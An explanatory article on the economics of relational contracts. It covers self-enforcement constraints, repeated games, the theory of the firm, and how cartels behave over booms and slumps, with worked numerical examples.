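# Relational contracts and when cooperation fails as one-time temptations grow

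## What holds an agreement together when no court enforces it?

A relational contract is an informal agreement that the parties keep because their continuing relationship is worth more to them than what they would gain by breaking the agreement. Suppliers and manufacturers depend on such agreements, and so do employers who promise bonuses, firms that secretly fix prices, and allied states. Economists and game theorists have worked out when these agreements can last. Their theory implies that an agreement that has held for years may still fail when one party has a large enough one-time gain from breaking it.

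In an invented example, a flower grower has promised a foreign buyer 10,000 roses a week at 20 cents a stem. In the week of Valentine's Day, the price rises to 28 cents at the flower auction, a spot market where people make immediate, one-off trades at the current price, with no continuing relationship. The grower can ship the roses as promised and collect $2,000, or she can sell them at the auction for $2,800 and tell the buyer that the crop failed. Selling at the auction would be reneging, which means breaking the agreement for an immediate gain. The extra $800 is her temptation, the additional payoff she would get now by reneging. *Relational Contracts* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2023) analyses the real rose trade in the same terms, and auction prices around Valentine's Day do run about 40% above those in an average week.

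The buyer can renege too. Once the roses arrive, he can claim they were wilted and refuse to pay, so his temptation is the full $2,000.

Taking these gains puts future trade at risk. Selling through the auction costs the grower more in transport and handling fees, and it rules out long-term planning with a buyer. If the buyer drops her, she will have to sell there every week. The auction is her outside option, meaning what a party can get if the relationship ends. The relationship value is the present value of continuing the relationship minus the value of that outside option.

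Present value depends on the discount factor, which is the value today, between 0 and 1, of one unit of payoff next period. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, $100 due in a year is worth about $59 now. With a factor of 0.9, it is worth 42 cents. Impatience and doubt about whether the relationship will last both lower the factor. For example, a grower who thinks her buyer may go bankrupt next month should value his future orders less. The agreement can hold as long as the temptation does not exceed the relationship value, a condition called the self-enforcement constraint.

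Higher stakes can mean larger payoffs in a single decision or across the whole relationship. A week-long price spike sharply increases the grower's temptation but hardly changes her relationship value, since everyone expects prices to come down again. If the buyer permanently doubles his order, temptation and relationship value grow together.

### Agreements that courts cannot enforce

Suing does little good in the rose trade, because roses perish so quickly that a judge could hardly establish what state they were in on arrival, and because grower and buyer live in different countries. Economists call performance unverifiable when both parties may know what happened but neither can prove it to an outsider. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, modeled employment this way. In their model, the firm sees how well an employee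 works, but a court can verify only payments of money and whether the person has the job. A court cannot tell whether someone quit or was fired, because a firm can make a job intolerable and a worker who wants to leave can behave badly enough to be dismissed.

Other agreements are hard to write down. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) gives the example of Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer whose success depends partly on bonuses that managers and workers both consider fair. No manual can define a fair bonus for a particular worker in a particular year. Similarly, Toyota asks its line workers to solve problems that it cannot list in advance.

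Some agreements have no court to enforce them. No court can compel states to keep their promises to each other, and firms that fix prices illegally cannot ask a judge to enforce their bargain. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that whoever performs first in such a situation has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed without some coercive power. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, cite that passage and ask how far trade can get without such power. They add that litigation is expensive even when a judge could measure performance, so the threat of losing a customer may be the cheapest enforcement available.

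### The prisoner's dilemma and the grim trigger

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran an experiment with the game in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about two prisoners. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect (the word for reneging in a game) without knowing what the other will choose. With one common set of numbers, a player's own payoffs are these:

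| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

R is the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection. A player who defects on a cooperator gets T, and the cooperator gets S. Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other player cooperates, a player gets T = 5 by defecting instead of R = 3. If the other defects, a player gets P = 1 by defecting instead of S = 0. Defection is better either way, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists often call T the "temptation" payoff, but in the economics of relational contracts the temptation is the difference T − R, here 2.

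Repetition can change the answer, because a player can respond tomorrow to what the other did today. But it does not when both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. The tenth round is a one-shot game, so both defect in it regardless of what happened before. Nothing they do in the ninth can then affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

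Real partners rarely know which encounter will be their last, though they can often set an upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the example of a shopkeeper and a customer who can be certain that they will never complete more than a trillion sales. The argument that cooperation unravels backward from the last encounter needs far more than such a limit. Each partner must be able to compute the precise day on which the relationship stops being worth protecting, and must know that the other has computed it too. Most theorists therefore assume that after every round there is some chance of another, and this continuation probability plays the same mathematical role as a discount factor. People seem to treat long games of known length in much the same way, defecting mainly in the last few rounds.

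In an open-ended game, cooperation can support itself. The simplest strategy that achieves this is the grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the first defection and then defects in every later round. Against a partner who plays it, a defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, while a cooperator gets 3 every round. After two rounds, both have a total of 6. After three, the cooperator leads by 9 to 7, and the gap widens by 2 each round after that. A player gains by defecting only if they discount the future heavily or expect the game to end soon. The partner is the punisher here, the party whose future response deters reneging.

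If two players are patient enough, both following the grim trigger is an equilibrium, since neither can gain by departing from it alone. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to defect no matter what can do no better than defect. Two players may therefore never cooperate, even if their relationship is valuable enough to sustain cooperation.

The punishment is also so harsh that after a defection both players would be better off forgiving and starting again. If both foresee this, the threat no longer deters cheating. MacLeod and Malcomson (2023), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment: Thirty Years On*, credit Eric van Damme (1989) with an answer. The players resume cooperation after a breach, but on terms that give all the future gains to the injured party. A grower caught cheating might keep her buyer, but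 at a price that leaves her no better off than the auction would. She then loses as much as if he had walked away, and he has no reason to offer her better terms.

### History of the idea

John Nash described the grim trigger in the early 1950s, in comments on a draft of Flood's report, and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. Businesspeople did not need this result to trade without binding contracts. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) reports interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms; nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin. Buyers and sellers routinely traded despite exchanging order forms whose small print conflicted. One packaging maker audited its records and found that three quarters of the 1953 orders it checked had produced no agreement on terms or no binding contract at all. All ten purchasing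 agents Macaulay asked expected to be able to cancel orders freely, paying only the seller's major expenses, although cancelling was legally a breach of contract.

None of the purchasing agents or sales managers Macaulay questioned about disputes had ever been in one that went through trial. "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business," one purchasing agent said. Macaulay warned that his sample, which leaned heavily towards machinery makers, might well be biased. Still, the interviews showed that businesses exchanged large sums based on understandings that nobody expected to take to court.

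In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1971) proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a supergame, a game repeated without end, by threatening to return permanently to the one-shot outcome. Fudenberg and Maskin single him out as an early exception in a literature that mostly left out discounting. That omission matters because, without discounting, any one-time gain is negligible against an infinite future, so no temptation is ever large enough to break an agreement.

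In the economic account Telser (1980) gave in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, each party decides alone whether to continue, and leaves exactly when the immediate gain from leaving exceeds the present value of the gains it expects from continuing.

A year later Klein and Leffler considered a firm that promises high quality but can secretly deliver low quality, and that loses every customer if it does, because they all find out. The firm still cheats if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of honest production, since the customers it loses were bringing it no profit. The price has to stay above that cost for the firm to have something to lose. Adam Smith had made a similar observation about goldsmiths, whose high wages he attributed to the precious materials people entrusted to them.

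Bull (1987), in *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts*, proved that an unwritten understanding between a worker and an employer, sustained by reputations inside the firm, can support efficient trade. MacLeod and Malcomson then worked out the full set of wage and performance levels that such understandings can support. They found that an agreement needs to give the two parties enough joint surplus over what they could get apart. How they divide that surplus does not affect whether the agreement can hold, and with suitable timing of payments they need no legally enforceable contract at all. If a dismissed worker could immediately find an equally good job, and the firm could replace him just as easily, neither would lose anything by reneging. Some unemployment, or some unfilled vacancies, therefore helps sustain these agreements.

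Malcomson (2010), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, recounts a well-known case of an agreement that broke down. In 1919 General Motors and Fisher Body agreed that Fisher would supply its car bodies for ten years. The arrangement worked until 1924. By then General Motors was buying far more bodies than either side had foreseen, and it wanted Fisher to invest heavily in a plant next to its Buick works in Flint. Fisher refused, and General Motors eventually bought the company. Benjamin Klein interprets this as a relational contract that failed because the required investment was more than the relationship could support, though other economists dispute his account.

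### Three reasons for keeping a promise

Most of these models assume that people keep promises because they would lose by breaking them. Klein and Leffler explicitly state that the managers in their model place no value on honesty. Macaulay attributes the behaviour of the people he interviewed to three motives rather than one.

Fear of losing the relationship is one thing that holds an agreement together. Sellers want repeat orders, and some industrial buyers sent their suppliers graded report cards. The partner does the punishing, and the motive disappears once there is no further business to lose. Gibbons and Henderson prefer to call confidence based on this motive "assurance" and reserve "trust" for something that does not rest on calculation.

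Firms keep agreements partly to protect their reputations with people outside the deal. Slow payers risked a bad report from the credit-rating firm Dun and Bradstreet, and purchasing agents gossiped about poor suppliers at trade meetings and country clubs. A shared norm might require outsiders to shun a firm that reneges. Outsiders might also learn from the breach what kind of firm it is and revise their expectations, which requires no norm of punishment. Macchiavello and Morjaria note that economists have used the same words for both mechanisms, though the two rest on different models.

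People may also keep their word for its own sake. Macaulay's businessmen said that one does not back out of a deal, and they may have meant it. Interviews cannot show how much this motive matters on its own, because a salesman who has dealt with the same purchasing agent for twenty years has all three motives at once. Measuring the value of the relationship does not isolate it either, since Macchiavello and Morjaria point out that the figure can include psychological and cultural payoffs along with future profits. The motives can be separated only in unusual circumstances. A grower who is about to retire has no future orders to protect, and if no other buyer will ever hear what she did, she has no reputation to protect either.

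Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, created roughly those circumstances in a laboratory in Jena with 192 students. Pairs of strangers chatted by computer, and most promised to be generous if chance put them in charge of the money. One member of each pair, the decider, then chose between keeping 14 euros, which left the other with nothing, and taking 10 euros, which gave the other a five-in-six chance of 12. No two students met more than once. Recipients never learned what the decider had chosen, so those who got nothing could not tell whether the decider had broken a promise or they had been unlucky.

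In Vanberg's experiment, half of the deciders got a new partner after the chat, often someone who had received the same promise from another person. Recipients did not know whether they had been switched, so they expected the same generosity either way, and the deciders knew that. Deciders who had made a promise and stayed with the same partner kept it 73% of the time. When switched to a partner who had received someone else's promise, they chose generously 54% of the time. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their own word, apart from any reluctance to disappoint others.

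Promising had an effect, but it explains only part of the generosity, since 52% of deciders who had promised nothing and kept their partner were generous anyway. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2020) argue in *Promises and Partner-Switch* that the students, who mostly exchanged promises, were in effect making informal agreements, and that the result may not carry over to a promise that only one side gives. The temptation was always 4 euros, so the experiment cannot show how much money it would take to overcome the wish to keep one's word.

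## How large must a one-time gain be before breaking an agreement pays?

A little algebra turns the self-enforcement constraint into a figure for the largest temptation a person will resist. Suppose the rose grower earns $10 a week more from her buyer than she would at the auction. Call this weekly benefit b and her discount factor d. If she ships the roses this week, she can expect the extra $10 next week, which is worth db to her today, and again the week after, which is worth d²b, and so on. Her relationship value V is the sum:

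V = db + d²b + d³b + …

Multiplying the series by d removes its first term, so dV = V − db. Solving for V gives

V = b × d/(1 − d).

If she reneges, she collects the temptation G once and loses V. The self-enforcement constraint is therefore

G ≤ b × d/(1 − d).

With b = $10 and d = 0.9, the fraction d/(1 − d) equals 9, so the largest temptation she will resist is $90. With d = 0.95 it is $190, and with d = 0.99 it is $990, which is more than the $800 she could gain in Valentine's week. To resist a one-time gain of G, she must be patient enough that d is at least G/(G + b), or about 0.988 for a gain of $800.

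When d is close to 1, even modest doubts about the future lower the limit sharply. Suppose a grower with a discount factor of 0.95 comes to believe that her buyer has a 5% chance of going bankrupt each week. Her effective factor falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and her limit drops from $190 to $93. A better outside option also lowers the limit. If auction fees fall and she could earn $5 a week more by selling at auction, b drops from $10 to $5 and her limit halves, even though the buyer treats her exactly as before.

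### Growth in all payoffs and growth in one

If every present and future payoff rises a thousandfold, the grower's decision stays the same. Her weekly benefit becomes $10,000 and, with d = 0.9, her limit becomes $90,000, so she still resists a temptation that has grown from $80 to $80,000. But if only the one-time gain rises, from $80 to $100, she breaks the agreement because the gain exceeds her original limit of $90.

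The same is true of the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs given earlier, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 extra points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so the grim trigger sustains cooperation whenever d is at least 0.5. Multiplying all four payoffs by 1,000 does not change that threshold. But if the payoff for defecting on a cooperator rises from 5 to 25 in a single round, the temptation in that round is 22 while the relationship value at d = 0.9 is still 18, so a player who cares only about points defects.

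High stakes therefore endanger an agreement only when the immediate gain from breaking it grows faster than the value of the future cooperation that would be lost. An agreement can also weaken while the temptation stays the same, if future cooperation becomes less valuable. If the grower expects her benefit to be $10 next week and to shrink by a tenth every week after that, her limit at d = 0.9 is about $47, compared with $90 if the benefit stayed at $10.

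The scaling result assumes that every extra dollar is worth the same to its recipient, as does the framework that Watson (2021) surveys in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*. People may value a windfall that pays off a mortgage differently from a thousand times as much weekly income, so multiplying every sum by 1,000 could change their decision in either direction.

### Temptations of random size

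Few people know in advance what temptations they will face. Suppose the grower's discount factor is 0.9 and, in 1% of weeks, a desperate florist offers her a deal that would earn her an extra $100. She will take the first such offer. The chance that the agreement survives 100 weeks is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and it will more likely than not have ended by week 70.

If the buyer also gains $10 a week from the relationship and understands her position, he should value it less from the start. He can count on each further week only with probability 0.99, so his effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, and the relationship is worth about $82 to him instead of $90. He would therefore break the agreement for smaller one-time gains, such as $85, that he would otherwise have resisted.

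The $82 leaves out what happens in the week of the breach. If a missed shipment would lose the buyer $50, the relationship is worth about $78 to him. The grower gains from a breach, and if she counts her chance of the florist's $100, the relationship is worth about $91 to her, slightly more than before. The prospect of a breach therefore gives the likely victim, rather than the likely offender, less reason to keep the agreement. The grower's reason to keep it can then weaken too, because once she realises that the buyer has become easier to tempt, she expects less from her future with him.

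If temptations have no upper limit, every such agreement ends eventually. However much the relationship is worth, as long as its value V is finite, there is some chance p that next week's temptation will exceed it. If that chance is the same every week, the probability of surviving n weeks is (1 − p) to the power n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Making the relationship more valuable lowers p but cannot make it zero.

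How long cooperation lasts depends on how often extreme temptations occur, which is hard to judge from the average temptation. Suppose a relationship is worth $90 and a temptation arises each week, with an average size of $10. If the sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which large values become rare very quickly, a temptation above $90 arrives about once in 8,100 weeks. If they follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $5, in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls only with the square of that size, it arrives about once in 324 weeks. Doubling the relationship's value to $180 lengthens the wait to more than a million years in the exponential case, but only to about 25 years in the Pareto case. Raising the relationship's value is therefore a weak defence when temptations have such a heavy tail.

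In many agreements, the gain from a single breach is limited. A rose grower who breaks a supply agreement for a week, for example, can gain no more than that week's roses would sell for. The parties can also change the terms when temptation is high. A cartel can cut its price during a boom so that its members gain less by undercutting it.

### When the parties can pay each other

So far, each side's share of the benefits has had to outweigh its own temptation. Payments between the two sides can relax that requirement. Suppose the relationship produces $10 a week, of which the grower gets $2 and the buyer $8, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. By reneging, the grower would lose future benefits worth $18 and the buyer would lose $72. If each faces a temptation of $40, the grower reneges. But if the buyer pays her $3 more every week, each gets $5 a week and has $45 to lose, so both can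 resist. Payments cannot sustain the agreement once the two temptations add up to more than $90, because they shift future benefits from one side to the other without increasing the total.

MacLeod and Malcomson used this pooling of the two constraints in their model of employment. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, worked out what the best such agreement looks like. An employer pays a fixed wage and promises a bonus that depends on results no court can verify; a negative bonus is a penalty that the worker is supposed to pay. The employer is most tempted to renege when she owes the largest bonus, and the worker when he owes the largest penalty. The gap between those two payments is their combined temptation. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of research on incentives, gives the resulting condition in a form equivalent to this:

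largest bonus − smallest bonus ≤ (s − s₀) × d/(1 − d),

where s is the surplus the two produce together each period and s₀ is what they would get in total if they parted. It is the same constraint as the grower's, with joint quantities in place of individual ones. With a joint benefit of $10 and d = 0.9, bonuses can range from zero to $90, or from a penalty of $45 to a bonus of $45.

Levin showed that the best contract can often be the same in every period. An employer can reward a good year with an immediate payment instead of equally valuable better terms in later years, then begin the next year with the original contract. This works because both sides value money in the same way. It makes the theory much easier to use, because nobody has to keep track of a long history of favours owed.

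The constraint also limits how much an agreement can ask for. If the employer cannot observe effort, the best contract has two levels of pay, because her strongest credible incentive is to pay the largest bonus the constraint allows for good results and the minimum for anything less. If only the worker knows how hard the work is on a given day, the best contract may ask for the same inefficient level of effort every day. An employer and a worker who understand their limit may therefore settle for a modest agreement they can keep, and an outsider would see no breach.

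### How ownership changes the temptation

A party's gain from reneging depends partly on who owns the goods. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) compares a firm that employs its supplier with one that buys from an independent business. The supplier's product has some value to other buyers but is worth more to this firm. The firm promises a bonus for high quality, which a court cannot verify.

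An employer who refuses to pay the bonus saves all of it, because she already owns the goods. If a firm refuses to pay an independent supplier's bonus, the supplier still owns the goods and the firm must bargain for them. Baker and his co-authors assume that the two settle on a price halfway between the goods' value to the firm and their value elsewhere, so the firm saves only the difference between that price and what it had promised.

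Suppose high quality is worth $20 more to the firm than low quality, and the promised bonus is also $20. With an employee, the combined temptation is $20. With an independent supplier, it is half the sum of that $20 and the range over which the goods' outside value can vary. If the outside value varies by $10, the combined temptation is $15, so the agreement is easier to sustain with a supplier than with an employee. If it varies by $60, the combined temptation rises to $40, because the supplier is more tempted to sell elsewhere when the outside value is high, and the firm is more tempted to pay less than it promised when the value is low. If the relationship is worth $30, the agreement with an employee can be sustained in both cases, but the agreement with a supplier can be sustained only when the outside value varies by $10.

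Baker and colleagues use this to explain why companies so often say they buy their suppliers to be sure of supply. That reason had puzzled economists because, in principle, a company can always get what it needs on the market by paying the going price. In their model, the company buys the supplier because a volatile price would otherwise keep tempting one side or the other to break their informal agreement.

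They also show why a firm cannot reproduce the market internally. Suppose it promises an employee exactly what he would earn as an independent seller. The promised payments vary with results, so the employer is sometimes tempted to withhold them. She would lose nothing by withholding them, because the relationship is worth no more than what the market already offers. Even a mediocre market can prevent an employment relationship that would have been better for both parties, because they lose less from a breach if they can fall back on the market afterward.

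Baker and his co-authors leave formal contracts out of the model. They derive the result about volatile prices for particular mathematical forms of cost and output, and they describe such results as exploratory. The more general point, that transferring ownership changes the temptation even when the promised payments stay the same, does not depend on those forms.

### The self-enforcing range

Klein (1996), in *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, asked which market conditions a given agreement can withstand, and called these its self-enforcing range. A hold-up, in which one party exploits the other's dependence to extract better terms, occurs when market conditions move outside that range.

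In the rose trade, a grower who gains $10 a week from the agreement and has a discount factor of 0.99 will forgo a one-time gain of up to $990. That is 9.9 cents for each of her 10,000 stems, so she ships as long as the auction price stays below about 30 cents, compared with the promised 20. The buyer gains $5 a week and has the same discount factor. If we set aside his temptation not to pay for roses he has received, he is tempted only when the auction price falls below the promised price. He will forgo a gain of up to $495, or about 5 cents a stem. The agreement therefore holds at auction prices between roughly 15 and 30 cents, so it would survive a Valentine's Day price of 28 cents but not 31 cents.

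Klein called what each party stands to lose its private enforcement capital, and argued that contract terms can move this capital to where the parties are likely to need it. If the buyer pays an extra $3 a week, the range shifts to about 18 to 33 cents, but its width barely changes because the total at stake is the same. A buyer and grower who expect price spikes more often than slumps should therefore give the grower more of the gains.

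In Klein's account, courts and private enforcement work together. Written terms can control some behaviour directly, so less depends on the relationship. But Baker and colleagues note that, in Klein's analysis, a firm may also renege on an informal understanding by insisting on the exact terms of the written contract. For instance, a buyer who had always let her supplier adjust the price in hard years could one year demand delivery at the written price.

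### Breaches that go unnoticed

The constraint above assumes that the injured party finds out about every breach at once, but the buyer might well believe the grower's excuse that her crop failed. *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement* (Miller, Olsen and Watson, 2020) includes a simple case in which a manager detects a worker's low effort only some of the time and never accuses a worker who has tried. The worker then weighs the effort he would save against the future loss multiplied by the probability of detection. If the buyer sees through the grower's excuse half the time, her limit at d = 0.9 falls from $90 to $45.

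Delayed detection similarly weakens the agreement. If she can cheat for two weeks before the buyer learns of it, she collects the gain from cheating twice and starts losing her benefit a week later than she otherwise would. The largest weekly gain she will resist is then about $43.

The ability to observe a breach also matters only if the other side is prepared to act on it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) analyses a game in which one player can accept a contract and then exploit it. If the other player complies no matter what, exploiting the contract always gives a payoff at least as high as keeping it. A player who complies only as long as the other does can remove that advantage, but only if they notice the violation.

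### Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

To address the temptation to forgive, Van Damme assumed that the injured party could claim all the later gains if it was still able to respond. Watson and his co-authors have since examined what happens when the two parties bargain over their future in every period and each has some power to hold out. Miller and colleagues point out that, in this case, threatening to return permanently to low effort and no pay is not credible.

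In Watson's example, a worker can take on a project that costs him 11 and earns his manager 19, for a joint gain of 8. A court can enforce a small bonus tied to a noisy signal of his effort, which pays him 2 on average. Doing the project therefore leaves him 9 worse off in the current period than doing nothing, and only what happens later can make up for it. If the manager's future payments could give him the entire gain of 8 a period when he has worked, and nothing when he has not, the constraint would be 9 ≤ 8 × d/(1 − d), which holds when the discount factor d is at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

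With real bargaining, the worker cannot count on the full 8, because the manager can refuse to pay when the reward is due. The worker can respond only by withholding effort, which would hurt both of them, so they negotiate. His share of the 8 depends on his bargaining power, which Watson represents by a number π between 0 and 1. The required discount factor rises to 9/(9 + 8π). With equal bargaining power, it is about 0.69. If the worker can capture only a tenth of the gains, it is about 0.92, and if he has no bargaining power, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

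Here, a worker who has shirked can still end up with nothing, but one who has done the work cannot collect the full reward he was promised. This qualifies the pooled constraint. Only the parties' total surplus matters when they simply choose whether to make agreed payments, and they can shift it to whoever needs it. If they can renegotiate those payments, the distribution of power between them also limits what they can promise.

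Theorists have not settled on how to model this bargaining. Watson criticises earlier definitions of a "renegotiation-proof" agreement because they do not describe the negotiation or allow for it to fail. Among the alternatives he reviews, Safronov and Strulovici (2018) let players punish someone for proposing a change that would benefit both, which allows more agreements to survive. In a stricter group of models, what happens if talks fail cannot depend on who cheated earlier. Two parties may then be unable to discipline each other without help from a wider group. The largest temptation an agreement can withstand therefore depends on which of these models fits the relationship, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one does.

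Renegotiation can also help motivate a worker. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a manager and a worker sign a contract that calls for mild monitoring now and intense monitoring in all future periods. Each period they agree to postpone the intense monitoring, so it happens only if their talks break down. The prospect of it widens the gap between the best and worst outcomes available to the worker, which gives him a reason to work.

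### When one side hides what the relationship is worth

In most of these models, both parties know the value of the relationship and make only promises they will keep. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, instead assumes that a firm knows its own outside option and its worker does not. For example, the firm might be planning to close the factory and move elsewhere, in which case it has little to lose by breaking its word.

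If the firm sets the terms, a firm with a good outside option wants to look committed, because it can then promise a large bonus, benefit from the worker's effort, and refuse to pay. A committed firm would like to prove that it is committed, but it cannot do so through its choice of contract. Any offer that convinced the worker would be even more attractive to the uncommitted firm, which could make the same offer and also has the option to renege. Halac proves that no pattern of offers fully separates the two types of firm.

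The worker can learn whether the firm is committed only by seeing whether it pays when a bonus is due, and until then he discounts its promises. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that the firm will not pay, a $50 bonus motivates him no more than a certain $40 would. When he is sufficiently confident that the firm is committed, the best arrangement has large bonuses and some risk of default. Incentives can then grow stronger as the firm keeps paying, although the chance of a breakup may grow too. When he is less confident, both kinds of firm offer a bonus small enough that even the uncommitted one would pay it.

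If the worker sets the terms, a committed firm may understate its commitment rather than exaggerate it, because a worker who knew how much the firm valued the relationship would demand a larger share.

Halac mentions several firms that broke informal promises. First Boston and Goldman Sachs unexpectedly cut their end-of-year bonuses, and IBM abandoned its understanding with employees that it would not lay them off. These cases fit her account, but they also fit Klein's, because a firm may have valued its relationships highly until business conditions changed. Employees may not wait to find out which explanation is right. When workers at Eastman Kodak grew anxious about restructuring and a possible takeover, the company introduced a formal plan that guaranteed severance pay.

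The size of the gain that would lead someone to break an agreement can also be private information. In *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026), someone issuing debt wants a large investment but is tempted to default once she has it. Only she knows how large the investment would have to be for her to default, and an investor who fears default has less reason to provide the large sum she wants.

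## Do cartels break down when demand booms?

Cartels let us test the self-enforcement constraint on real agreements. A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high instead of competing, but each member can gain by charging a little less and taking its rivals' customers. During a boom that everyone expects to pass, a cartel member is in the same position as the rose grower in Valentine's week. It can take more customers now, while the future profits it puts at risk hardly change.

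Rotemberg and Saloner (1984) worked out how firms that understand this danger would set prices in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*. The paper was published in a journal in 1986, and later theories of collusion over the business cycle build on it or dispute it. In the basic model, identical firms compete indefinitely and observe demand before choosing their prices. Demand in each period is independent of demand in the others. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, so a tiny price cut wins the whole market. The firms respond to any such cut with the grim trigger, charging no more than their costs from then on.

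Suppose two firms split the market equally. If they charge what a monopolist would charge, the industry earns 20 in a boom and 10 in a slump, and the two are equally likely each period. In a boom a firm can keep its 10 or undercut its rival and take all 20, so its temptation is 10. In a slump its temptation is 5. It expects to earn 7.5 in an average future period, so with a discount factor of d it resists the temptation in a boom only if

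10 ≤ 7.5 × d/(1 − d),

which requires d to be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. In a slump, a discount factor of 0.4 would be enough.

If d is 0.55, the future profits are worth only about 9.2, and full collusion fails in booms. The firms can still save their agreement by charging less in booms. If the industry earns x in a boom, each firm's temptation is x/2 and its average future profit is (x/2 + 5)/2, so the constraint becomes

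x/2 ≤ (x/4 + 2.5) × 0.55/0.45.

The largest x that satisfies the condition is about 15.7. Cutting boom profit only to 18.3, twice the 9.2 each firm stood to lose, would not be enough, because lower boom profits also make the agreement less valuable.

When the discount factor is 0.5, two colluding firms can earn no more in a boom than in a slump, and below 0.5 they cannot collude. Collusion is harder with more firms because a firm that cheats takes every other firm's customers. Five firms need a discount factor of at least 0.8.

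Swings in demand cause the problem, since average demand is high enough to sustain collusion. If the industry could earn a steady 15 every period, two firms with a discount factor of 0.55 could charge the monopoly price indefinitely. Each would gain 7.5 by undercutting the other once, but lose about 9.2 in discounted future profit.

### Lower prices in booms

Because demand in this model is independent from one period to the next, a firm that cheats loses the same future profits in a boom as in a slump. That fixed loss limits what each firm can earn in any one period. Once demand is strong enough for profits to reach the limit, the firms have to offset any further increase in demand with a lower price.

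The price cut can be large. Suppose production costs nothing, a boom doubles the number of customers, and the quantity they buy falls linearly with price, reaching zero at $20. A monopolist would charge $10 in booms and slumps alike. Small departures from that price barely reduce profit, so the two firms have to cut their price to about $5.40 to bring boom profit down from 20 to 15.7.

The price in this market falls by almost half when demand doubles because the firms have agreed in advance to charge less when the temptation to undercut each other is greatest. An observer might well call this a price war, but neither firm has broken the agreement or punished the other.

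Many cartels may be unable to adjust prices this finely. Rotemberg and Saloner also consider firms that can choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive one, and those firms do compete openly when demand is high. In the two-firm example, that restriction would end collusion altogether at d = 0.55. If the firms earned nothing in booms, the profits each firm could expect from future slumps would be worth about 3.1, too little to deter it from taking an extra 5 in a slump.

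Some cartels keep prices fixed for long periods. *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2002) mentions a group of European cartonboard producers that changed its price only every six months. In the paper's model, each firm's costs vary and are hidden from its rivals. Patient firms often do best by all charging one fixed price. Less patient firms may have to let a member with unusually low costs charge less, and perhaps only when demand is high. The original prediction therefore survives in this more realistic setting, but only for firms close to the limit of what they can sustain.

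The temptation to cheat also depends on whether a firm can serve the customers it attracts. When costs rise steeply with output, a firm will not want to supply the whole market, and Rotemberg and Saloner find that prices can start rising again once demand is very high. Fabra (2006), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, adds that limited capacity softens the punishment for cheating. If firms are producing near capacity, even a price war leaves them with decent profits in good times, so a firm loses less by cheating when demand is growing.

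### Price wars without cheating

Unlike Rotemberg and Saloner, Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, assume that firms cannot see how strong demand is. Each firm knows only its own output and the market price, so it cannot tell whether a low price comes from weak demand or from a rival secretly producing too much. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all produce at competitive levels for a fixed time and then go back to colluding.

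A version with two price-setting firms shows how this works. When there are customers, the firms share a profit of 15, but in one period out of ten the customers stay away. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand has vanished or its rival has undercut it, so both firms respond to such a period with a price war in which neither makes a profit. Let the discount factor be 0.9 and suppose that each war lasts two periods. The value V of the agreement to each firm then satisfies

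V = 0.9 × (7.5 + 0.9V) + 0.1 × 0.9³V,

which gives a V of about 57.6. A firm that starts a war delays its return to cooperation by two periods, which costs it about 9.9, and that outweighs the 7.5 it could gain by cheating. A one-period war would cost it only about 5.6 and would not deter it.

Neither firm ever cheats in this example, but on average a two-period price war follows every ten periods of cooperation. Both firms know that each war starts with bad luck, but they fight it anyway because if they excused every bad period, either could cheat and blame the market.

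In Green and Porter's theory, an unexplained fall in demand sets off a price war, whereas Rotemberg and Saloner expect low prices when everyone can see that demand is high. Green and Porter also warn against reading repeated price wars as a series of failed attempts to form a cartel, since a working cartel could have them too.

### What firms expect to happen next

Booms and slumps usually last for a while, so current demand helps predict future demand. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, model firms that can foresee changes in demand. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but the firms find it hardest to collude during a recession, when they expect poor profits and so have less to lose from a price war.

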